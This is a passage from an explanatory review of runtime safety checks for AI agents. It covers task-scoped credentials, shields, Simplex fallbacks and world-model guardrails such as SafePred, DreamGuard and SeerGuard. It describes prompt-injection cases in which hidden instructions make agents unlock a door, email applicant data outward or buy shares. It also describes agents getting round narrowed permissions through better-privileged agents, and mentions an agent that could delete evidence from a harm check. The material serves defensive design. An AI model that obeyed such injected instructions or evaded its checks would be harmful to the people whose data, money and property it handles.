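Splitting a budget among sub-agents can leave money with those that don't need it. If four sub-agents have $2,500 each, none can pay a $4,200 invoice, even if the other three have nothing to buy. A single counter for the group's spending avoids this, but every payment then has to go through it. A macaroon with a spending limit also needs such a counter, because its signature proves its conditions but not how much its holders have spent.

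One approval can similarly lead to repeated actions. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which agents acted on a single approval several times when they retried, delegated or resumed after a crash. Each attempt had a new single-use token, so every token passed its check. To prevent this, the issuer had to keep a persistent count of how many times agents had used each approval.

### Access that ends with the task

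Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, ties every credential to one task. An administrator first approves a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system permits only the actions that lie in all three of

*D*(task) = template ∩ user's permissions ∩ agent service's permissions,

and then applies any further restrictions from the owners of the data. The credential expires no later than the task does. It also works only with a secret key held by the software around the model, so someone who finds the token in a log can't use it alone.

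During the task, the system can remove permissions but never add them. When the agent requests protected data, the system holds back the response, removes the permissions that would be dangerous once the agent has the data, and releases the data only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two of the firm's ledgers and is allowed to open support cases with the processor. It loses that permission when it fetches the report. One ledger contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, and the system refuses the resulting call.

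This resembles Schneider's rule against sending after reading, but this restriction covers the whole task, including work by sub-agents. If the system tracked each agent separately, an agent that had read the ledger could pass its contents to one that had read nothing private and could therefore still send email. Silverlock reports no measurements of the design and acknowledges that data could still leak through a still-approved destination.

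The design also assumes that each task has one fixed authority behind it. Silverlock considers an agent serving a team in which Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not. If the agent summarises a discussion using Alice's data and Bob then asks about it, the answer could reveal the figures. Restricting the agent to what both are allowed to see would prevent this but make it less useful to Alice. FIDES-style labels on each item might help, but Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that carries them from the source to the answer.

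### When the sub-agent has wider permissions

Narrowing a credential achieves little if the sub-agent already has stronger permissions of its own. Suppose the firm takes delete_record away from the invoice agent but runs a records agent that has it. If the records agent's monitor checks only that agent's own permissions, the invoice agent can still get entries deleted by asking the records agent to do it.

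Ji and colleagues staged a version of this in AIOS-AutoGen, a system in which agents broadcast messages to each other. A user installs a third-party web-search agent with hidden instructions to have the front door unlocked before each search. The search agent has no tool for unlocking doors, so it broadcasts the request, and the trusted smart-lock agent carries it out. The attack also works with a search agent that has no hidden instructions if a page it retrieves contains the instruction.

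Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL doesn't solve the problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages, and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the messaging agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added the email.

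They also proved that this weakness is general. In any hierarchy with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data shape an agent's plan, as long as the agents can do ordinary things such as read something and pass it on. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the contents of the variables.

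On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection reduced task completion on the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points. Separate CaMeL agents are probably more vulnerable than the 0.2% suggests, because the benchmark adapts attacks written for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the handover could target it.

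Multi-CaMeL controls which text can shape a plan, but it doesn't settle whose permissions should count. A strict rule would allow an action only if every agent in the chain has permission for it. This would stop the invoice agent from using the records agent to delete anything. But firms often create specialised agents so that others don't need their tools, and the rule would make those agents useless to any agent without the same permissions. Hardy's approach fits better here because the manager can issue a capability for deleting one particular entry. The invoice agent can pass it along with its request, and the records agent would use it instead of its general permission. Some tokens record the chain of agents behind a request, which helps later investigations but restricts nothing unless a policy uses the record.

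Another approach is mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every agent, and no agent can waive them by passing its rights to another. SEAgent, built by Ji and colleagues, labels agents, tools and databases by properties such as trustworthiness and sensitivity. It records each message and tool call as an arrow in a graph, then checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool whose sensitivity is rated above low, however many agents lie between them. The path from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the door matches this rule, so SEAgent blocks the command to unlock the door.

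SEAgent stopped every attack in two single-agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, where 39.1% of attacks succeeded without it. There is less evidence that it works with several agents. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the defence on the smart-lock case, but ran their larger multi-agent benchmark without labels or enforced policies, so it measured only speed and task completion. They also assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them, so their rules check for untrusted sources. If a trusted invoice agent asked for a deletion by mistake, the request would match no rule, and SEAgent would allow it because it does not refuse unmatched calls by default.

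## Computing every possible outcome when the rules are known

A payment can go to a listed supplier, stay within every budget and use properly delegated permission, yet still leave the firm unable to pay its rent. Catching this requires calculating the account's possible balances afterwards. Ordinary software can do that before the payment runs, provided someone can specify what each action may do and what else may happen in the meantime.

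### The safe region

Researchers usually write Post(*s*, *a*) for the states that may follow action *a* in state *s*, the set called Next(*s*, *a*) earlier. The check must cover more than whether each of those states is safe, because a safe state can still make later harm unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. Just before the edge, a car at full speed has not yet fallen, but braking can no longer save it, so the check has to slow the car down long before that.

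Let *W* be the largest set of safe states in which every state *s* has at least one action *a* with Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*. From anywhere in this safe region, the agent can stay inside it whatever chance and other actors do. A shield, a check that removes actions from which safety can no longer be assured, allows *a* in state *s* only if

Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*.

Software can find *W* by elimination. It starts with the set of all safe states and removes any state where every action might lead outside the set. Some of the remaining states may then have no safe action left, so it repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. This always ends if the number of states is finite.

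Suppose the invoice agent's account holds $10,000 and the firm never wants it to fall below $2,000. Other debits will take either $1,000 or $3,000 today, and again either $1,000 or $3,000 tomorrow. No money comes in, and the check looks only at these two days. The agent can pay before each day's debit, or pay nothing. Working backwards, a balance is in the safe region if it is

- at least $2,000 after both debits;
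- at least $5,000 with one debit to come;
- at least $8,000 with two debits to come.

If the agent pays *p* dollars today, the account will hold either $9,000 − *p* or $7,000 − *p* after today's debit. Both amounts must be at least $5,000, so the shield allows a payment of up to $2,000. If the agent pays $2,000 and today's debit is only $1,000, the account will hold $7,000 and the agent can pay another $2,000 tomorrow.

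### Worst-case and probabilistic checks

The $2,000 limit comes from a worst-case check, which requires only the possible debits, not their probabilities. Suppose the firm also knows that each day's debit is $3,000 with probability 0.1, independently of the other day's.

| Debits over the two days | Probability | Largest payment that leaves $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 both days | 81% | $6,000 |
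| $1,000 one day, $3,000 the other | 18% | $4,000 |
| $3,000 both days | 1% | $2,000 |

A firm that accepts a 1% risk can allow a payment of $4,000, because the balance then falls below the $2,000 floor only if both debits are large. But paying the timber supplier's $4,200 invoice would take the balance below that floor if at least one debit were large, which has a probability of 19%.

The probabilistic check allows twice as much as the worst-case check, but it depends on more assumptions. If large debits tend to come on consecutive days, the chance of two in a row could be as high as 10%. An independent 1% risk taken every week adds up to about a 41% chance of breaching the floor at least once in a year.

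Probabilities are better suited to accidents than to opponents, who can choose the worst possible moment to act. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that can do both probabilistic and worst-case checks. In one simulated world, the agent may slip into lava, and the shield uses risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. In another, an adversary tries to catch the agent, and the shield checks actions against the worst move the adversary could make.

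### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

Much of the research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties. Without a shield, the agent may have to crash many times before it learns not to.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a set of safety rules and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move that the model permits and the agent responds. The safe region is the set of positions from which the agent can always avoid breaking a rule. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice with a safe one.

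One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 more litres could flow in before the valve can close again. The software derived the 93-litre limit, which was not in the rules, from a game with 602 states in less than a second.

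In a simple driving simulation, an agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two safety rules without changing the agent's performance. But an agent can come to depend on its shield. If the shield silently replaces unsafe choices and the agent gets the reward for the replacement, the agent has no reason to stop making those choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

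A worst-case shield can block nearly everything when chance plays a large part. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed allowing actions that are only somewhat riskier than the safest one. Let *v*(*a*) be the lowest probability of failure that the agent can still achieve after action *a*, and let *v*\* be the lowest such value among all its available actions. For a chosen number *δ* between 0 and 1, the shield allows *a* if

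*δ* · *v*(*a*) ≤ *v*\*.

With *δ* = 0.5, for example, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest.

They tested this on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. With one ghost in a small maze, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts it rose from 4% to 40%, and with three from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in a much larger maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield, but the shield improved its scores. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player.

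### Keeping the total risk within a limit

Jansen's rule compares each action with the safest alternative, so it doesn't limit the overall probability of failure. It can be too strict. The invoice agent can always pay nothing, at no risk, so *v*\* is zero. Any *δ* above zero then blocks every payment that carries any risk, and the limit goes back to $2,000. The rule can also be too loose. Where every action is somewhat risky, the agent can choose an action slightly riskier than the safest one at each step until the total risk is far too high.

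Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.) Every task they tested had a riskless course of action, so Jansen's original rule allowed no risky choices. A variant that compares risks by subtraction allowed too much risk. In a battery-management task, an agent that ignored safety failed with probability 47.9%, and the variant left this unchanged even when the limit was 1%.

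They also proved that no shield of this general kind can both guarantee a limit on risk and allow every safe way of behaving. Suppose chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability. On each side it can take a safe action or one that certainly ends in failure, and the principal accepts a 50% risk. An agent that would take the bad action on only one side is within the limit, but one that would take it on both sides always fails. When the agent goes left and chooses the bad action, the shield can't observe what it would have done on the right. Blocking the bad action on either side may interfere with an acceptable agent, but allowing it on both sides permits certain failure. Schneider's monitors had the same difficulty with rules that compare one run with another.

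Heck and colleagues therefore settle for a shield that is safe and can't allow anything more without becoming unsafe. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through the choices in a log of the agent's behaviour and adds each one if the riskiest combination of permitted choices keeps the probability of failure within the limit. In the larger of two simulated drone-delivery tasks, an agent that ignored safety failed with probability 91.2%. With a limit of 20%, a worst-case shield allowed only 16% of the agent's choices. A version of the new shield that learned between runs allowed 73.3%, with a failure probability of 19.7%.

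The shield must not change during a run. If it added the bad action whenever the agent asked for it, it would approve that action on the left in some runs and on the right in others, and the agent would always fail.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the dilemma by making the agent divide up its risk in advance. The agent starts with a budget, such as a 1% chance of failure. Before each action, it assigns a share of risk to every state that might follow, and the average of those shares must not exceed what it has left. In the left-or-right example, the agent has to commit to taking the risk on one side before chance decides where it goes. For a $4,000 payment by the invoice agent, the average works out as

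0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

If today's debit is small, the agent has no risk allowance left and can't pay anything more tomorrow. If it is large, tomorrow's debit has a 10% chance of breaching the floor.

The main concern is that nobody knows the probabilities exactly. Suppose the firm has records for 20 days, and the debit was $3,000 on two of them. The best estimate is 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. If the true figure is 32%, the chance of two large debits is about 10%, ten times the 1% the firm accepted. Even with 1,000 days of records and 100 large debits, the upper limit is 12%, so the risk could still be 1.4%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute the shield for the worst probabilities within such intervals, so its guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals.

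In tests, shields based on single best estimates often fell short of the required level of safety when data were limited. The cautious shields met it, but they lowered the agent's rewards, and with very little data the method sometimes couldn't produce a shield. Each test measured safety over only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments. The method also needs samples of every action in every state that matters for safety. A simulator can supply those samples, but a firm can't collect them by repeatedly overdrawing its real account.

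### A trusted fallback controller

Engineers used a simpler approach, the Simplex architecture, for aircraft and industrial machines long before shields. They let a complex controller run the system only while a simple, trusted one could still take over safely.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can prove correct and a slow one that has been proven correct. The system runs the fast program first and prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any item. It then checks that the list is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if the fast program is full of errors or is replaced by a person sorting by hand.

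A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because it may be impossible to tell whether the command is the right one. The system can instead check whether the trusted controller could recover from the resulting state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set of permitted states that the system never leaves once the trusted controller takes over. This set lies within the safe region *W* and is often smaller, because *W* also includes states from which only a more capable controller could recover. A common design switches to the trusted controller slightly early, with a margin based on how fast the system can change between two checks.

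The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers. The main one is sophisticated and new to that aircraft, while the second uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had used for over 25 years. According to Sha, the main controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the second can handle. Some fallbacks are much simpler. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a ground-collision avoidance system whose fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

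For the invoice agent, the fallback could be an ordinary program that makes only scheduled payments the manager has already approved. Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the trusted part, that the trusted part runs in time, and that it still works when everything else has failed. A fallback that reads a ledger the agent can edit would not meet the first requirement.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues later showed, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe. In their simulations, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also covers returning control to the complex controller once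 the system is safe and stable enough.

### Checking a self-driving car's plans on the road

A self-driving car meets too many situations for anyone to check them all in advance. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, put the number of distinct traffic situations at 10⁸² or more. Their system checks each plan while the car is driving, in a cycle of four steps:

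1. It calculates every position that each other road user could lawfully reach in the next few seconds.
2. It takes the first part of the path that the car's ordinary planner wants to follow and adds a fail-safe ending, such as braking or swerving onto the hard shoulder.
3. It calculates all the space the car might occupy along this combined path, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect steering.
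4. If this space never overlaps with the other road users' possible positions, the car may start on the path. If no new path passes, the car follows the fail-safe ending from the previous cycle.

Let *C*(*t*) be the space the car might occupy at time *t*, and *R*(*t*) the space that the others might occupy. A path passes if

*C*(*t*) ∩ *R*(*t*) = ∅ at every time *t* up to the horizon.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) makes the argument by induction for a similar system. The car starts with a verified fail-safe plan and replaces it only with another verified plan, so it always has one.

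Assuming that other road users act lawfully keeps the predictions manageable. Pek and colleagues initially assume that other cars don't reverse along a lane or move into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the system stops assuming that this driver will follow it. The whole calculation took 16 milliseconds in a simulated motorway scene and 14 milliseconds in a city scene with a pedestrian who crosses on a red light.

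The car stays safe however bad its ordinary planner is. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested a planner that ignored all other road users, in critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car still followed only safe paths. The method guarantees a property called legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules, though someone who breaks the rules can still hit it.

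*SanDRA* (2025) applies this approach to a car whose driving decisions come from a language model. The system uses other vehicles' most likely movements to rule out decisions that would break traffic rules. To prevent collisions, it considers every lawful movement those vehicles could make and computes fail-safe plans in parallel. The language model itself doesn't have to be proven safe, because its decisions take effect only if they pass these separate checks.

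### Where the calculation breaks down

The number of states grows very quickly. If the invoice agent has 40 invoices, each of which may or may not be paid, there are about a trillion combinations. The usual remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. For example, a check on the account's minimum balance can use the total of the payments and ignore which invoices they were for. In Pac-Man, the dots don't affect whether the player can collide with a ghost, so Jansen and colleagues dropped them from the model and cut the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². Even then, they had to limit the calculation to ten steps ahead and compute the risk from each ghost separately, and the largest maze took nearly six hours.

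Longer horizons also make a worst-case check overcautious. If the invoice agent's shield checked three days ahead, it would have to allow for debits of $9,000, and the account would already be outside the safe region. Likewise, the further ahead a car's software checks, the more of the road other vehicles might occupy, until no free space remains. *Tackling Occlusions* points out that a gentle fail-safe stop takes longer, so it needs a longer horizon and makes the car more hesitant. Pek and colleagues verify only the first part of the planned path and its fail-safe ending, because many plans that fail the check now will pass once new measurements reduce the uncertainty.

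In the three-day example, even paying nothing might take the balance down to $1,000, so the shield has no safe action to allow. Jansen and colleagues have their shield choose the least risky action in such cases, but this no longer guarantees safety. Stopping partway through a task can also be harmful, even though doing nothing seems like an obvious fallback for many software agents. Suppose an agent corrects a ledger entry by deleting it and writing a new one. If a shield stops the agent between these steps, the firm's nightly program will find no payment recorded and pay the supplier again. The check should therefore treat the two steps as one, or approve the deletion only if the agent is certain to be able to write the new entry.

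All of these guarantees depend on the model. Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested their method on a real car in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, and state that it guarantees safety only for the uncertainties and behaviours they modelled. If a $5,000 debit arrives after the invoice agent has made its permitted $2,000 payment, the account will hold $3,000 with another debit to come. It may end up empty even though the calculation was correct, because the list of possible debits was incomplete. The model also has to include uncertainty about the present. If a colleague may have spent up to $500 that hasn't yet reached the ledger, the safe payment falls to $1,500. For some actions, such as sending an email to an annoyed supplier, nobody can list every possible result, so a check has to rely on a learned model instead.

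### The operating domain as a limit on authority

An automated system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. For a slow city car, it might cover roads with a 30 km/h limit, temperatures above freezing and nothing worse than light rain. The domain can also serve as a limit on the agent's authority, if the agent keeps a permission only while the conditions hold. The invoice agent might be allowed to pay only while

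- no other debit has exceeded $3,000 in a day;
- the ledger matches the bank's own records;
- the bank is processing transfers normally.

If any of these fails, the reference monitor withdraws the pay tool and the fallback program takes over. Shajari's trading agent similarly loses authority when a market disruption undermines the assumptions behind its tests.

A shield doesn't necessarily withdraw the agent's permission when an observation contradicts the model. In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game if the environment does something the model ruled out, and the shield then stops restricting the agent's actions. This makes sense mathematically, because the guarantee covers only environments that fit the model. In a real system, however, it would remove the restrictions just when the model had proved wrong. The monitor therefore needs a separate rule that withdraws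 the permission as soon as such an observation occurs.

The width of the domain also affects what the agent can do inside it. If the firm assumed daily debits never exceed $2,000, the worst-case check would allow a payment of $4,000 instead of $2,000. But with the probabilities above, a $3,000 debit would take the agent outside its domain in 19% of two-day periods, sometimes after the agent had made the larger payment. If the firm instead assumed debits could reach $5,000, the agent would rarely leave its domain, but it could not pay anything.

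## Predicting outcomes when the rules are not known

When nobody can list an action's possible results, a guardrail can use a world model to predict the likely ones. The world model is usually a language model. It has learned from a lot of text what happens when someone deletes a file or ignores a bill, so it can make a reasonable guess about cases that no rule covers.

### How SafePred checks an action

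*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one example, an agent tries to get a project's code running by changing the computer's main Python installation. This fixes the immediate problem, so a check of only the immediate effects would probably allow it. But other software depends on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the whole system.

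Before the agent starts, a language model turns the relevant safety documents into a list of rules and merges any duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. It then handles each proposed action as follows:

1. The world model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the rules, the agent's current plan and up to seven recent steps.
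2. It predicts what will visibly change on the screen straight after the action.
3. It predicts the longer-term effect, such as whether the action will move the task forward, create an obstacle or do something irreversible.
4. It names the rules that these consequences would break and explains why.
5. A fixed formula turns the broken rules into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs.
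6. Otherwise, the world model writes a warning that describes the problem and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check, up to a maximum number of attempts.

Suppose the invoice agent is about to delete the ledger entry for a payment to the timber supplier because the name is misspelt. The short-term prediction is that the entry disappears. The longer-term prediction should be that the nightly program finds an order with no payment and pays the supplier again. SafePred could then block the deletion under a rule against duplicate payments. But the world model cannot predict the second payment unless its input mentions the nightly program.

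SafePred predicts the longer-term effect without simulating the steps in between. Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable because at any point the screen may change or an attacker may add text to it. In one test, an agent was about to run a script that needed an administrator's password. The world model predicted that the agent would write a placeholder password into the command, where it could end up in logs. After the warning, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for a person to type it.

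### The evidence for SafePred

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max, a larger language model, as the world model. On 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, the agent followed the rules in 87 without a guardrail and in 99 with SafePred. The number of tasks it completed rose from 22 to 35. On WASP, which tests web agents against prompt injection, rule-following rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. With HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current state, rule-following was 93% on OS-Harm and 92.9% on WASP.

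The evidence on delayed harm, the main reason to predict outcomes, is much more limited. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these even without a guardrail, so SafePred could improve only three. A general safety instruction in the prompt also raised the number to 44, but the agent then completed only one of the tasks. The paper reports that SafePred completed 35.0% of the 44 tasks, which is not a whole number of tasks. The rate for all 100 tasks is also 35.0%, so the figure is probably a copying error.

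SafePred also nearly doubled the number of tokens per task and roughly tripled the running time. (Tokens here are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, not credentials.)

### DreamGuard's running risk scores

Much of this overhead comes from having a large language model reread the agent's history at every step. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small recurrent network. The network keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the run and updates it after each step, so checks don't slow down as the run gets longer.

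For each proposed action, the network draws one possible next state, represented as a list of numbers, and uses it to compute two scores between 0 and 1. The hazard score *h* estimates whether the action will cause immediate harm. The accumulated-risk score estimates whether the run is heading for harm within the next few steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link to the folder. Each step looks routine, but the accumulated-risk score should rise before the agent creates the link.

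To train the accumulated-risk score, Lin and colleagues gave each step in a harmful run a target value. A step *d* steps before the first harmful action has the target

e^(−(*d* − 1)/*ρ*),

where *ρ* controls how quickly the target falls with distance. Steps too far from the harm have a target of zero. Because early signs of trouble are weak, DreamGuard smooths this score in two ways: a long-running average *m* and an average *r* over the most recent steps. It then combines them with the hazard score:

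*S* = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*h*)(1 − *w*₂*m*)(1 − *w*₃*r*).

The weights *w* determine how much each score counts, and *S* is high if any weighted score is high. DreamGuard blocks the action if *h* reaches one threshold, holds it if *S* reaches another, and otherwise allows it.

The thresholds come from runs known to be safe. With 99 such runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the method takes the highest value of *S* in each run, sorts these values from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as the threshold. A new safe run of the same kind then has about a 5% chance of reaching it. This doesn't hold for runs of a different kind. Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on the SafetyDrift benchmark, where it wrongly stopped 3.7% of the safe runs they had set aside for testing. With the same thresholds, it wrongly stopped 29.4% of safe runs on AgentDojo.

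On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard stopped 96.3% of harmful runs before the first harmful action, on average 3.6 steps early. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark with more immediate dangers, it intervened that early in only 34.8% of harmful runs. Each check took about 25 milliseconds.

Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred, and it did much worse than in its own paper. On SafetyDrift, it caught 37.0% of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 44.4% of the safe ones. DreamGuard had an advantage on SafetyDrift because it had trained on similar runs. But on AgentDojo, which was new to DreamGuard too, SafePred caught 33.5% of harmful runs and DreamGuard caught 76.9%, although SafePred raised far fewer false alarms.

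DreamGuard trades detail for speed. Its scores don't show which rule an action would break or what the agent could do instead, so it can stop an agent but can't help it find a safer way to finish its task.

### SeerGuard's predicted screens

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate phones, where a single tap can buy something or delete a conversation. The guardrail first refuses plainly harmful instructions from the user. Then, before each action, a model receives a screenshot and the proposed action, describes the next screen in words, labels the action safe or unsafe and gives a reason. The model doesn't generate an image of the next screen because the safety check depends on what will happen, such as a payment page opening, and not on how the page will look. An unsafe label ends the task, so the agent can't revise the action.

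Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. In 136 of the high-risk tasks, the user's instruction looked harmless and the danger appeared only on the phone. In one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to check the latest post in a photo app, and the post contained an instruction to buy 100 shares of Nvidia. SeerGuard stopped the agent from opening the trading app.

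The paper combines its results into weighted scores, but the underlying rates can be worked out from them. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks the agent carried out from about 37% to 13%, but it also cut the share of low-risk tasks completed from about 92% to 65%. The second drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "minimal usability loss". One training example may help explain it. A user asks for a white T-shirt from Amazon, the agent presses the checkout button, and the action is labelled "unsafe" because the payment is unauthorised, even though the user had asked for the purchase.

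The predictions were often wrong. SeerGuard's model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people.

### One predicted future and the outcomes it misses

All three guardrails judge an action by a single predicted future. The times below come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

| | Prediction for each action | If the action looks risky | Time per check |
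|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | One description of the next screen and one of the longer-term effect | Agent revises its plan and tries again | 7 to 19 seconds |
| DreamGuard | One random draw of the next state, as numbers | Holds or blocks the action | About 0.025 seconds |
| SeerGuard | One description of the next screen | Ends the task | About 1.7 seconds |

In the example with two days of uncertain debits, checking only the most likely outcome (two small debits) would let the agent pay $6,000, although the balance would then have a 19% chance of falling below the $2,000 floor. Checking one randomly drawn outcome is hardly better, because only 19% of checks would include a large debit. A well-trained risk score can partly make up for this by giving a moderate value to an action that usually goes well, but the principal then depends on the score being accurate.

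### What repeated simulation can establish

A check can cover more of the outcome set by running a simulator many times and counting how often harm occurs. Suppose the simulated harm has probability *p* in each run. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

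If 300 runs show no overdraft, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without an overdraft. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use this "rule of 3" when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns that seeing no harm doesn't prove there is none, since much depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. Likewise, a simulation that only checks for overdrafts can't show whether the agent pays an invoice twice.

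The runs must also be independent. A language model set to give its most likely answer every time could produce the same prediction 300 times, which is no more informative than one prediction.

Letting the agent try again after a rejection also weakens the bound. An action with a 3% chance of causing harm has about a 5% chance of showing no harm in 100 simulated runs. If the agent proposes 20 such actions and the check simulates each one 100 times, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. A check that allows retries therefore needs more runs per proposal or a limit on the number of proposals.

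The bound's main limitation is that it applies only to the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the possibility that a colleague has already paid by company card, even a million runs without a failure provide no evidence about that risk.

### Bounding harm when several theories fit the data

The simulator might be wrong, so a more cautious check would also consider other explanations of what the agent has observed. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose considering both whether each theory of the world predicts harm and how plausible that theory is. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. If the members vote on whether an action is harmful, the one with the correct theory may be outvoted. Following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but it could rule out almost any action,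 because someone can usually invent a theory in which the action is disastrous.

Plausibility here is a Bayesian posterior. It is proportional to how likely the theory seemed beforehand (its prior), multiplied by how well it predicted the data. Write *P*(*T* | *D*) for the plausibility of theory *T* given data *D*, and *h*(*T*) for the probability of harm if *T* is true. The check finds the theory with the largest value of

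*P*(*T* | *D*) · *h*(*T*)

and uses that theory's *h*(*T*) as its bound on the risk. If the bound is too high, it rejects the action.

Suppose a transfer to the timber supplier has stalled and the agent plans to send it again. If the bank later releases the first transfer, the firm pays twice. The table uses invented figures for three theories about the bank.

| What the bank does with stalled transfers | Plausibility | Risk of paying twice | Product |
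|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always cancels them | 80% | 1% | 0.008 |
| Sometimes releases them | 15% | 20% | 0.030 |
| Usually releases them | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

The average risk, weighted by plausibility, is 8.3%. But the third theory has the largest product, so the bound is 90% and the check rejects the payment. If further records raise the plausibility of the first theory to 98% and cut the others to 1.5% and 0.5%, the first theory has the largest product and the bound drops to 1%.

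This works once there is enough data because the true theory, *T*\*, eventually becomes the most plausible. Let *C* be the theory the check selects. By definition, its product is at least as large as that of the true theory:

*P*(*T*\* | *D*) · *h*(*T*\*) ≤ *P*(*C* | *D*) · *h*(*C*).

If the true theory is also at least as plausible as *C*, then *h*(*T*\*) can't exceed *h*(*C*), so the selected theory's risk is an upper bound on the true risk.

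The proof requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. If nobody has included a theory in which a colleague pays by card, no amount of data will add it. This version of the proof also assumes independent observations, and it shows that enough data exists without showing how much is needed. If the bank usually releases stalled transfers but happened to release few of those in the early records, the 1% bound will be wrong. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for data that are not independent, such as an agent's own history. In general, their bounds hold only with a certain probability, and raising that probability usually loosens the bound.

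The main practical obstacle is computing the plausibilities. A realistic set of theories is far too large to go through one by one, so a machine-learning system would have to approximate them, and errors in the approximation could make the bound too low. Someone also has to provide information about what counts as harm, and an agent might be able to tamper with it. If the check used the ledger to detect duplicate payments, for example, an agent with delete_record could remove the evidence.

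### Three levels of prediction in four agents

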